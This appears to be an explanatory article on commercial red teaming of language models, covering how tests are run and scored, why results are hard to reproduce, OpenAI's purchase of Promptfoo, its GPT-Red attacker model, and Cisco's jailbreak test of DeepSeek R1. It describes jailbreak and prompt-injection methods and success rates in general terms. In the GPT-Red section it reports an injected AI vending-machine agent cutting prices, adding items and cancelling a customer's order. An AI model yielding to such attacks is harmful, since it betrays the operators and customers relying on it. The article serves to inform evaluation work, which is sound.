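# Commercial AI red teaming and the reproducibility of undisclosed safety tests

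## What commercial red teaming is and what it means to repeat a test

Red teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find out how it fails. In AI, the system is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, or a product built on one. A failure is an output or action that the owner meant to prevent, such as giving instructions for making a weapon or revealing a stranger's bank details. AI developers attack their own models, and they and the companies that deploy those models also pay outside firms to do it. A firm that sells red teaming, or software for it, is a vendor.

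Vendors and their clients often keep the prompts, tools and scoring rules secret. The public may then learn that a model withstood most attacks, but nobody outside can rerun the test. How much this matters depends on the kind of repetition intended, because some kinds require far more disclosure than others.

### From war games to chatbots

The US military formally used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s, when it modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour against a "blue team" that represented the United States, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). The idea then spread to computer security, where people with hacking skills imitate an attacker and try to get into a particular building or network. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) describes this practice as relatively mature.

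Testers of a language model learn what it is not supposed to do, then prompt it repeatedly, changing strategy as they go, until the model does it or time runs out. There is often nothing to break into, and whether testers have "broken" the model can be a matter of opinion, unlike whether someone has entered a locked server.

People confuse red teaming with several related kinds of test, such as benchmarks. A benchmark has fixed questions and a fixed way of marking the answers, whereas a red teamer adapts each attempt to the previous reply. Some red-teaming software blurs this difference. A separate CSET survey of 23 red-teaming tools and resources found that some, such as Nvidia's Garak, run a ready-made set of attacks much as a benchmark would. Others, such as Inspect from the UK government's AI Security Institute, provide only the software for running tests, and testers supply their own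 prompts.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do at all, such as whether it can provide enough chemistry to help a poisoner. Red teaming, in the strict sense, tests whether someone can get that help despite the model's safeguards. CSET noted that people often use the two terms interchangeably. As a remedy, it suggested also attacking a version of the model without safeguards and comparing the results.

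In a penetration test, security experts look for actual holes in a computer system, while red teamers start from a particular adversary and work out where it could do damage. An audit checks a system or an organisation against stated requirements. Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning, which seems right, that red teaming "is not an audit" and that people who treat it as one may share less about their weaknesses.

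### One engagement, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a bank builds a customer-service chatbot on a model rented from a developer, then hires a vendor to test whether the chatbot will give away customers' account details. Secrecy is typical at each step but not universal, because contracts differ.

The bank and the vendor set the test's scope by agreeing on a threat model, which describes the attacker, the system and the harm. Here the attacker is a stranger with an ordinary login, and the harm is any output that contains another customer's data. The threat model determines which attacks are allowed and what counts as a failure. Both parties know it, but a regulator sees it only if a rule requires it or the bank chooses to share it, and the public gets a phrase at most. The risks the parties left out are often more useful to know than the ones they included, and Feffer and colleagues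 recommended that reports name the significant risks a team knowingly did not probe.

**Access.** The vendor may get only the access a customer has, or it may also see the standing instructions the bank gives the model, or receive a copy with some safeguards turned off. The developer normally withholds a commercial model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from both the bank and the vendor, and may not disclose how its filters work.

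The vendor sends 200 different attack prompts and tries each up to five times. Its attacks are a large part of what it sells, so even the bank may see only the ones that worked. Regulators and the public rarely see any, partly because real attackers could use published attacks.

**Scoring.** A judge, either a person or another model, decides whether each output counts as a success for the attacker. Over half of the tools that CSET could run against a model used AI judges, and CSET found no discussion of the judges' reliability in the tools' documentation. Vendors tend to keep the judge's instructions private. Without them, the bank's regulator cannot tell whether the judge counted half an account number as a leak.

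**Report.** Under this judge's rule, 30 of the 200 prompts produced the forbidden behaviour at least once in up to five tries, an attack success rate of 15%. The bank receives the report and perhaps the log of every prompt and reply. A regulator may get a summary, and the public may get one sentence. If the client is a model developer, the public may instead get a paragraph in the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards.

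After the bank changes the chatbot to fix the problems, the vendor attacks it again. If the vendor reuses the same 200 prompts, a lower success rate may only mean that the bank blocked those prompts. If the vendor writes new ones, the success rates before and after the fix don't measure quite the same thing. Outsiders seldom learn whether the vendor reused its prompts or what the bank changed.

### Who counts as a third party

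The developer carries out first-party testing, a contractor hired by the developer carries out second-party testing, and an outsider independent of the developer carries out third-party testing. The bank developed the chatbot, so its vendor is a second-party tester. The bank chose the vendor, pays it and can decide what it may publish. A university group that attacks the same chatbot on its own budget and does not answer to the bank is a third-party tester.

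Many companies and researchers would nonetheless call the vendor a third party, since in everyday business English the term covers a separate firm that neither makes nor uses the product. Feffer and colleagues write of "third-party or external organizations" as though the words were interchangeable. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for standard reports of AI flaws, uses the phrase "independent, third-party evaluation". The word "independent" matters there because "third-party" alone does not specify who paid for the evaluation.

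### Three ways of repeating a test

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, defines three terms that fit red teaming well. Repeatability means that the same team gets the same result again with the same setup. Reproducibility means that a different team gets the same result with the original team's setup. Replicability means that a different team gets a consistent result with a setup it built itself.

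In the bank's case, the vendor shows that its result is repeatable if it runs its 200 prompts again next week and gets about 15%. If a rival firm receives the prompts, the tools and the judge, and also gets about 15%, it has reproduced the result. If the rival has only a description of the test, writes its own attacks and gets a similar figure, it has replicated the result.

Researchers use "reproducibility" and "replicability" inconsistently. In *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), the ACM swapped its definitions of reproduced and replicated results, so older computing papers use the terms the other way round. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) uses "replicability" for getting the same reported results from the same data, code and model, and "reproducibility" for getting similar findings from the same model on new data.

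Repeating a test also requires a definition of the "same result". *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes three standards: identical output, a score that stays within a set tolerance after part of the setup changes, and overall figures that agree within a declared interval across repeated runs. The third is the sensible standard for an attack success rate, because the chatbot can't be expected to leak the same account in the same words each time.

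| | Repeatability | Reproducibility | Replicability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Vendor keeps them on file | Full text goes to the second team | A description of the attacker and the forbidden output |
| Model version | Exact version, still available | Exact version, open to the second team | The version that the claim covers |
| Sampling settings | On file | Exact values | Exact values |
| Number of attempts | On file | Prompts, and tries per prompt | Prompts, and tries per prompt |
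| Tools | A working copy | The tools, or use of them | What the tools could do |
| Scoring rule | Same judge, same instructions | Same judge, same instructions | A definition that another judge can apply |

A vendor can establish repeatability in complete secrecy, so a claim that a test is "repeatable" may be true and still give outsiders nothing to check. Outsiders can't reproduce a test without its prompts, but they can replicate it with their own prompts if they know the model version, the number of tries and the scoring rule, none of which would help an attacker much. If the second team's attacks succeed more often, the first test may have been poor or the second team may just have better attackers, and it is hard to tell which without the original prompts.

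### Why a model is harder to retest than ordinary software

An ordinary program usually does the same thing when given the same input, but a language model may not, because it chooses its output partly at random. At each step it assigns a score *z* to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, then picks token *i* with probability exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) divided by the sum of exp(*zⱼ*/*T*) over all tokens *j*. *T* is the temperature, one of the sampling settings. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly across tokens, and a temperature of 0 means the model always takes the top-scoring token.

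A hosted model's output can vary even at temperature 0, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. The provider's servers process many users' requests together, and the mix slightly alters the arithmetic. Successive requests may also run on different chips.

The effect can be large enough to matter. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) reports a finance experiment in which two runs of the same model on identical data disagreed 12%, 15% or 20% of the time, depending on the model. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports that an AI judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items at temperature 0. Neither experiment involved red teaming, but the bank's vendor relies on a chatbot and a judge, and both may vary in this way.

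Hosted models also change. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that a provider can alter the model behind an address without telling anyone, whereas a software team normally chooses when to adopt a new version of a component. Chauvin and colleagues looked for such changes by sending the single letter "x" every hour to 189 hosted models from 10 providers, for more than four months, and comparing the probabilities returned. They flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public, where users might expect the most stability. None appeared on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The two providers that replied to questions about suspected changes declined to give details. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, so some of the 37 may have made no difference to safety. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) observes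 that nobody can replicate work on a closed model after its provider retires it.

Missing materials may be a bigger obstacle than either randomness or drift. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 18 software-engineering studies that used OpenAI models and had shared their code and data. Only five were complete enough to run. The team fully reproduced none of them, though two seemed partly reproducible. The studies came from academics who had tried to share everything, which a vendor has no reason to do.

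The results also depend on the attackers. People differ in skill, patience and what they think of trying, and a second team cannot duplicate the first team's thinking. The time available also affects what they find. In one exercise that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, testers with a time limit kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce.

Changing only the instructions can change a red-teaming result. Feffer, two of the 2024 co-authors (Anusha Sinha and Hoda Heidari) and new colleagues tested this in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026). They rewrote five real sets of instructions into 45 versions, gave each version to the same automated attacker, and launched 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they did not. Naming a different kind of harm changed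 the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, close to the 1.31 for changing the target model. The evidence on worked examples is weaker, because the examples were tied to particular templates. The experiment used no human attackers, so it did not measure the effect of human skill.

The study concludes that a success rate is "uninterpretable" without the instructions given to the testers. That is fair for anyone comparing the 15% with another firm's figure, but a little strong for the bank, which has 30 real leaks to fix whatever the vendor's staff were told. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), written at a security vendor's research arm, makes the general point that changing the attack procedure, scoring rule, threat model or sampling changes the rate even though the model stays the same.

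### How practice looked in 2024, and since

Criticism of the field usually starts from a 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues, who examined 104 research papers and six public cases, including OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, Microsoft's tests of Bing Chat and a mass event at the DEF CON hacker conference. The purpose of the testing ranged from assessing one national-security risk to finding "harmful" behaviour in general. Crowdworkers and event visitors had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two of the developers' efforts lasted six or seven months. Examples of the bad behaviour found were public for only three of the six cases, and one of those three included a full set of 38,961 attacks. Testers found problems in all six cases, but none led to a decision to withhold the model, and it was often unclear whether the developer had addressed the problems. Feffer and colleagues concluded that offering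 red teaming as the answer to every risk verged on "security theater".

A CSET workshop in December 2024, with participants from companies, government and universities, found no agreed best practices. CSET thought companies had understandable reasons for withholding details, including protecting proprietary data and the danger of revealing how they look for weaknesses. Participants from every background still wanted more openness.

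In April 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC registered a red-teaming specification, ISO/IEC 42119-7, to cover terminology and methods for planning and conducting assessments. The certification company SGS still listed it as under development in *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026). SmartCitiesWorld reported that Singapore has proposed a companion standard on benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI.

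Disclosure has changed less. The 2026 study by Feffer and colleagues also reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, and found that some published their instructions in full, some withheld them to prevent misuse, and some mentioned red teaming without describing the instructions. Reports of individual flaws can also lack important details. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting flaws, whose forms have between 7 and 53 fields. Developers told them that fixing a flaw requires knowing the model, its version and the channel the tester used to access it. Most of the forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box.

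## OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo and the market for red-teaming firms

Promptfoo, a start-up that made software for attacking AI applications, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the day of its release in December 2025 and reported that most of its stronger attacks worked. Three months later OpenAI agreed to buy the company, which would give it ownership of a tool that people had used to check many developers' models.

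Ian Webster began writing Promptfoo in his spare time while he led a language-model team at the chat service Discord, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. He and Michael D'Angelo founded the company in 2024. The software automatically attacks a customer's application by sending it messages through the chat window or programming interface. It records each attack that succeeds and uses the result to refine the next one. The core program is free and open source under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and change it. Large companies pay for extra features. The bank in the earlier example could have run the program without hiring a vendor's staff.

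In July 2025, Webster and D'Angelo counted more than 125,000 developers among their users in *Promptfoo Raises $18.4M Series A to Build the Definitive AI Security Stack*. The announcement gave the number of Fortune 500 companies running Promptfoo in production as "more than 30" in one place and "40+" in another. By March 2026, the founders were reporting 350,000 developers, as well as teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500, or at least 125 companies. Some of that growth may come from a looser definition, since a team that relies on Promptfoo may only use the free version. The Next Web noted that Promptfoo's website listed teams at Anthropic and Google as users.

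OpenAI (2026) announced the purchase on 9 March and said it would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents (programs that take actions as well as answer questions). On 16 March, Promptfoo announced in a notice posted with its code that it had joined OpenAI.

OpenAI did not disclose the price. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* cites the data firm PitchBook for a valuation of $86 million after Promptfoo's July 2025 funding round. Toolradar, a software review site, gives the same number as roughly what OpenAI paid. Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) also cites PitchBook but gives a valuation of $119 million after a $22 million round, although Promptfoo announced a round of $18.4 million. Both numbers are valuations from the year before the sale, and OpenAI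 may have paid much more or less.

OpenAI promised to keep building the open-source project. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo added that the tool would keep supporting "a diverse range of providers and models", which covers testing rivals' models. Neither statement addressed whether Promptfoo would still publish attacks on new OpenAI models, as it had with GPT-5.2, now that such tests would be first-party.

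Customers' main fear was that support for other developers' models would decline. In *OpenAI Acquires Promptfoo, Gaining 25% Foothold in Fortune 500 Enterprises*, Ashley (2026) advised companies that used Promptfoo with several providers to assess how locked in they were, because Frontier's commercial plans might create pressure to restrict the tool. Toolradar reported that teams that wanted an independent tester were uneasy.

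A later dispute showed that a model supplier may also cut off a tool after another company buys it. When SpaceX bought the coding tool Cursor, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying Cursor with models because it did not trust SpaceX to keep to its terms. It proposed a shutoff date of 12 November 2026. Promptfoo looks less exposed than Cursor, since its users generally bring their own access keys and a rival would have to turn away its own customers to block it.

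The promises have held so far. *Promptfoo*, a review by Cankurt updated in November 2026, still lists the MIT licence and support for Anthropic's and Google's models. In June, OpenAI (2026) told users of its own Evals service that it was winding the service down and recommended Promptfoo instead. In its migration guide, OpenAI warns that some scores may differ between the two systems and that users should validate any AI judge they recreate. A company that moved its tests to Promptfoo and kept its old pass mark could mistake a difference caused by the new judge for a change in its model.

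### The other sellers

Promptfoo was one of many small specialists. Established penetration-testing firms have added AI to their services, and large security companies sell red teaming as part of a wider package. Contest organisers such as Gray Swan offer prizes to members of the public who can break a model. Data-labelling firms, which pay people to write and mark training examples, can use similar workforces to attack models. Consultancies sometimes buy the service themselves. Milliman had the specialist DeepKeep attack an agent that Milliman had developed, and then published a paper on the exercise.

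The size of this market is hard to state, partly because security companies that sell red teaming as part of a package don't need to price it separately. The specialist firms are small. Promptfoo had raised about $23.4 million and employed 23 people when OpenAI bought it. Harmony Intelligence, a for-profit firm that tests models for catastrophic risks, had four research engineers after its first year and had worked with two leading AI developers and a government.

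Security companies have bought many of the specialists. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024. In 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, SentinelOne bought Prompt Security, Check Point bought Lakera, Zscaler bought SPLX, and F5 agreed to pay $180 million for CalypsoAI. Sacra's *Bundling Threatens Independent AI Security* plausibly attributes this to central security teams, which prefer fewer suppliers, one invoice and a company they have already approved. On that account, independent firms can still compete by testing more deeply and staying neutral between developers. Promptfoo gave up much of its claim to neutrality when it joined OpenAI.

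Meta's deal with Scale AI, a large data-labelling firm, shows how much neutrality can matter to customers. In June 2025 Meta, which develops its own models, invested about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Reuters reported within days that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. The worry was that Meta might learn about Google's research through Google's training data, so the episode is only indirect evidence about red teaming. Most of Promptfoo's customers deploy models rather than develop them, so they probably have less to hide from OpenAI than Google had from Meta.

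### What each payer rewards

A tester hired by a developer has a reason to go easy, because it would like to be hired again. In *Third-Party Evals*, Soroush Pour, who runs Harmony Intelligence, complained that testing was still voluntary and that developers therefore had too little incentive to prioritise it. Voluntary testing also leaves developers free to choose a gentler tester. Pour credited part of his firm's success to understanding its partners' constraints and doing what was possible instead of holding out for a "gold plated version". That is sensible advice for a small firm, but it also shows how a client can shape a test even when the results are honestly reported.

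This does not prove that hired red teamers soften their reports. The best evidence that payment biases a tester's findings comes from outside AI, from pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Promptfoo's history is weak evidence against such pressure, because OpenAI bought the company even after it had publicly embarrassed OpenAI. But OpenAI was buying a popular tool, and a consultant who sells only reports might not fare as well.

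A company that deploys a model has more reason to want its flaws found, since it bears the consequences of any leak, but the manager who orders the test may mainly want permission to launch. Ashley reports that 78% of chief information officers in Futurum's research named governance, compliance and data security as the top barriers to expanding their use of AI, and he treats Promptfoo's product as a way to get stalled projects approved. Futurum, his employer, also does paid work for technology companies. Promptfoo offered customers a way to "meet compliance requirements without friction". A client with that aim has little reason to pay extra for a more thorough test.

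Firms that test without an invitation have the opposite incentive, because a dramatic failure brings them publicity. Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI's GPT-5* (2025) reports that the two start-ups jailbroke the model within about a day of its release in August 2025. NeuralTrust credited a technique it had introduced and named in June. SPLX's co-founder Ante Gojsalic told CyberScoop that the model was "terrible" and no better than some open-source models. Microsoft, which had its own commercial interest because it offers OpenAI's models to its customers, had said that internal red teaming found "one of the strongest AI safety profiles" of any OpenAI model.

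Promptfoo was faster still with GPT-5.2, making its first critical finding about half an hour after release, according to its *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* (2025). The attack success rate rose from 4.3% at baseline to 61.0% with single-message attacks and 78.5% with attacks spread over several messages. Promptfoo was more restrained about the work than one would expect given the incentive, calling it an early, targeted assessment and "not a full security review".

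OpenAI's later work suggests that the weakness these firms reported was real. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its in-house attacker, GPT-Red, could break nearly every model it faced up to GPT-5.5, including later models than the two the start-ups had attacked. The comparison is loose because GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, which hides an attacker's instructions in material the model reads as it works, whereas the start-ups mainly tried jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its own rules. The desire for publicity is more likely to distort which results start-ups publish than whether those results are true. A post about a model that resisted attack would win a start-up few customers, so nobody can work out how often models fail from the failures that vendors choose to announce.

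Firms that also sell defences gain more directly from alarm. Conley and Chang (2026) wrote *Proprietary Problems* for Cisco, which sells protection for AI systems. The subtitle uses the word "collapse" to describe how leading closed models respond to repeated pressure. In their milder summary, they argue that success rates from single messages may be a poor basis for security decisions, because models rank differently when the attacker can continue the conversation. Other teams can check this independently of Cisco by running their own attacks.

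Promptfoo had a similar interest, since its platform also offered guardrails and monitoring (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Combining red teaming with these products can help a customer, because each successful attack shows what to fix. But a vendor that writes both the attacks and the filter can easily produce a flattering demonstration by making sure the filter stops those attacks.

Vendors can reply that reputation keeps them honest, because a firm with many clients would lose more from being caught hiding one client's failures than it would gain by pleasing that client. This argument is strongest when outsiders can check the results. Anyone with access to GPT-5.2 and Promptfoo's free software could have run their own attacks and complained if the published rates were far off. The argument is weaker for private reports. If the bank's chatbot leaks account data a year after a clean test, the bank's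 customers may never learn who tested it, and the vendor can answer that the attack was new or that the bank had since changed the chatbot.

### Why buyers struggle to judge a test

The economist George Akerlof described the underlying problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), with used cars as his example. Sellers know which cars are bad, but buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that reflects average quality. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price. As they withdraw, average quality falls, and so does the price.

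Careful red-teaming vendors could be driven out of the market if buyers can't tell them from careless ones. Suppose a careful test costs a vendor $70,000 to run and is worth $100,000 to the buyer, while a careless one costs $10,000 and is worth $20,000. If half the vendors are careful, a buyer who can't tell which should pay at most the average value, ($100,000 + $20,000) / 2 = $60,000. A careful vendor loses $10,000 on each job at that price, so it leaves the market or switches to careless tests. Once buyers realise that only careless tests remain, they offer no more than $20,000. No careful tests are then sold, even though both sides would gain from one at, say, $85,000.

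Akerlof's argument applies more to some red-teaming reports than to others. A buyer can rerun a successful attack that a report describes. A report of few failures is much harder to check, because either a strong system or weak testers could have produced it. Even a report full of failures may show little skill. RockCyber's *AI Red Team Evaluation Methods* (2026), a security blog post, criticizes most of what vendors sell as AI red teaming as "a slide deck of jailbreaks", each showing that one prompt worked once on one version of a system.

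Akerlof discussed guarantees and brand names among other remedies. A vendor cannot sensibly guarantee that nobody will ever break a chatbot. Brand names are easier to supply, and may be another reason buyers turn to large security companies whose AI tests they cannot judge.

### OWASP's criteria for choosing a vendor

Buyers can also ask to see how the vendor works. In February, OWASP (2026), a nonprofit known for its lists of common software flaws, published a guide for this, *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling*. The guide separates simple systems, such as chatbots, from advanced ones, such as agents that use tools, and lists good and bad signs in a vendor.

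Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* advises buyers to look for attacks that run over several messages and for tests designed around their own system that turn up something new. A person should verify every serious finding. For an agent, the vendor should test its actions as well as its text, and check whether anything planted in its memory affects later sessions. Warning signs include a stock library of known attacks presented as original work, and promises of one-click testing or complete coverage.

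The guide treats reproducible results as essential because models behave differently from run to run. OWASP warns against scores when the vendor doesn't explain how it calculated severity or how to reproduce the result. Vendors should be able to rerun their tests whenever the client changes the system, and to keep logs detailed enough to replay a multi-step attack exactly. A replay can show the client what happened, but measuring how often the attack still works requires repeated runs.

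RockCyber gives a more concrete list of what to record for each finding: the exact input, the system's version and configuration, the full output, the tester's access and the type of harm. This is enough to recheck a single failure, but not a success rate. RockCyber also recommends that the client decide before testing starts how severe a finding must be to block a release, because a client that decides afterwards will move the threshold to meet the launch date.

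The German penetration-testing firm usd reviewed the guide in *OWASP "Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0"* (2026). It interpreted the reproducibility criterion as requiring success rates and clear logs of attack attempts. It found the split between simple and advanced systems too crude, since a supposedly simple chatbot may have access to sensitive data. It also thought the guide gave automated tools too much prominence. usd has a commercial interest in this last criticism because it sells testing by humans, but the criticism may still be right.

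The guide's readers are buyers, and the records it calls for go to them. A vendor could meet every criterion and still publish nothing.

### GPT-Red and the move in-house

Developers can also avoid having to judge vendors by doing more of the red teaming themselves. OpenAI's early red teaming was mostly manual, and it brought in outside experts to test its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022, according to its *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024). By 2026 the company considered human testing too slow to keep up, and on 15 July it announced an automated replacement for part of that work in *GPT‑Red* (2026).

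GPT-Red is a language model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. During training it faced a group of defending models in simulated tasks. Each task had a threat model that defined what the attacker could control, such as the body of an email, and what counted as a success. GPT-Red was rewarded for causing a valid failure, and the defenders for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI used about as much computing power on this as on some of its largest post-training runs, which is far beyond the means of a start-up with 23 staff.

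OpenAI then compared GPT-Red with human red teamers on attack scenarios from an earlier study that GPT-Red had not trained on. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. The announcement does not give the number of attempts or the time each side had, and more of either would raise the share of scenarios in which at least one attack works. In a separate trial, GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office and then attacked the real one. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth more than $100 and offered it for 50 cents too, and cancelled another customer's order.

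OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train its next model, GPT-5.6. In test scenarios kept out of training, the strongest version of that model failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. But the model had already trained against GPT-Red, and it may do worse against a different attacker. OpenAI will not release GPT-Red (SiliconANGLE, 2026), because it says the model has dangerous skills, so outsiders will need a different attacker to check the 0.05% figure.

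Leading developers will probably buy fewer routine attacks from vendors, because GPT-Red can produce them more cheaply and in greater variety. OpenAI says it will continue with human and third-party red teaming, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes work it began with four outside organisations in November 2026. OpenAI still needs outsiders mainly to make a judgement that it cannot credibly make about itself, and a start-up with a library of attacks may not be the obvious choice for that.

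Companies that deploy models are a more promising market. Alice, a vendor, argues that GPT-Red does not fix the problems in a customer's own agent. Alice has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is sound, because a more robust model does not help a bank whose chatbot has permission to open every account. *GPT-Red Is Setting the Tone* (Schmidt and Xu, 2026), a note from the research firm Gartner, predicts that companies that sell AI products will need robust automated red teaming to earn customers' trust. Many of them will have to buy it. But vendors in this market now compete with OpenAI, which plans to make Promptfoo's tests a standard part of Frontier.

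## Cisco's test of DeepSeek R1 and what an attack success rate measures

In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention with R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. It rivalled OpenAI's o1, reportedly at a small fraction of the usual training cost. On 31 January, Cisco published a security test of R1 by researchers from the University of Pennsylvania and Robust Intelligence, a specialist firm Cisco had bought the year before. They attacked the model with 50 harmful requests, and it complied with all of them, an attack success rate of 100%. The press repeated that figure within days.

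R1 is now an old model, and the result matters mainly as history. It is still a good example of what an attack success rate measures, because Cisco explained a fair amount of its method but left out details needed to rerun the test from its post.

### What Cisco published

The requests came from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 forbidden behaviours in seven categories, including cybercrime and misinformation. Cisco drew 50 of these behaviours at random. For each one, an automated attacker searched for a way to make the model comply, and Cisco counted a success if the attacker found one. Software detected refusals, and people helped verify the jailbreaks. Cisco set the temperature to 0 and said this made the attacks reproducible. The whole assessment cost less than $50.

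Cisco did not list the 50 requests in its post, name the attack algorithm or give the number of attempts allowed per request. It promised to discuss the algorithm later. It also left out the judge's instructions, the share of outputs that a person checked and any estimate of how often the judge was wrong. In the comments, one reader asked what size of R1 Cisco had used, and another asked for the detailed procedure "so we can reproduce the results". Neither got a reply on the page.

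Setting the temperature to 0 helps reproducibility less than Cisco suggested. A hosted model's output can vary even at 0, and the setting applies only to the model under attack. If the attacker was also a language model, as in the team's earlier published method, its choices could vary between runs too.

No outside team appears to have reproduced Cisco's test, though HarmBench is public and DeepSeek released R1's weights, which makes replication easier. The security firm Adversa AI also found R1 very easy to jailbreak, according to Futurism. Adversa's result supports Cisco's general finding but not the exact figure.

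Press accounts were unclear about what Cisco had counted. Fortune (2025) wrote that the researchers "bombarded" R1 with 50 common jailbreak prompts, or trick questions. But the 50 prompts described what the attacker wanted R1 to do, and the algorithm generated the jailbreaks. Fortune's wording implies 50 attempts and 50 successes, though the attacker may have made many more attempts. The $50 budget gives only a rough upper limit on the number.

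Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". The test gives little support for this, and checking it would require training similar models in different ways and attacking them all. Meta's Llama 3.1, which was neither cheap to train nor a reasoning model, did almost as badly as R1, while o1-preview, the other reasoning model in the comparison, did best. Cisco, which sells third-party guardrails, ended its summary by recommending them.

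Newer models have not uniformly improved. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI reported attack success rates of 98% to 100% against DeepSeek-V4-Pro in every area it tested, using attackers with little skill. Among OpenAI's models, most of Promptfoo's stronger attacks succeeded against GPT-5.2, whereas nearly all direct prompt injections from GPT-Red failed against GPT-5.6, which had trained against that attacker. None of these tests used Cisco's requests or its attacker, so they can't show how far models have improved since R1. Conley and Chang also question apparent progress on the usual benchmarks, which report one rate from single messages. They cite meta-analyses that link those scores to models' growing general capability rather than to real gains in safety.

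### How the method moves the number

Fifty requests are a small sample. If the attacker could get R1 to comply with a share *p* of all the requests that Cisco might have drawn, the chance of 50 successes in 50 trials is *p*⁵⁰, which falls to 2.5% when *p* is about 0.93. The 95% confidence interval for *p* therefore runs from about 93% to 100%.

Cisco's post gave the other models' rates in a chart, and the press passed them on with some damage. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* has the figures for o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* has Llama's, along with 86% for "GPT 1.5 Pro", a model that does not exist. Comments under Cisco's post indicate that the 86% belonged to GPT-4o. The same calculation gives each model an interval:

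| Model | Reported rate | Successes in 50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 50 | 93% to 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 96% | 48 | 86% to 99.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 43 | 73% to 94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 18 | 23% to 51% |
| o1-preview | 26% | 13 | 15% to 40% |

SecurityWeek correctly reported that DeepSeek R1 was the only model with a 100% attack success rate. But only two more requests succeeded against R1 than against Llama, a gap that could be due to chance. The gap of five requests between Claude and o1-preview could be too. Even if every request that succeeded against o1-preview also succeeded against Claude, leaving only five on which they differed, those five would all succeed against the same model about one time in 16 if the two models were equally robust. The gap of 37 requests between R1 and o1-preview is far too large to be due to chance.

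These intervals account only for the random sampling of prompts from HarmBench. They leave out the effects of a better attacker, errors in judging the responses, and harmful requests unlike those in HarmBench, any of which can matter more than the sample size.

The number of attempts matters a great deal. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

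1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ.

If each attack attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Two testers could therefore correctly report attack success rates of 2% and 64% for the same model, if one measures success per attempt and the other measures success within 50 attempts.

The formula also assumes that every request is equally likely to succeed. Suppose instead that two requests in 100 always work and the other 98 never do. The success rate is then 2% whether the attacker tries each request once or 50 times. Converting a one-attempt rate into a 50-attempt rate therefore requires the results for each request, which vendors seldom publish.

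The judge can distort a rate too. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the reported rate will be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

If the true rate is 5% and the judge correctly flags 90% of real successes but also flags 4% of failures, the reported rate is 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.04 × 0.95 = 0.083, or 8.3%. Nearly half of the reported successes are false alarms. A tester who has measured both error rates can recover the true rate by calculating (0.083 − 0.04) / (0.90 − 0.04) = 0.05, but an outsider who doesn't have those error rates can't.

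Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely for each request. Suppose a model that never fails is attacked 50 times per request, and the same judge wrongly flags 4% of its outputs. If those mistakes are independent, the judge will flag at least one output for 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87%, of the requests. Cisco's human checks would guard against this if people reviewed every claimed success.

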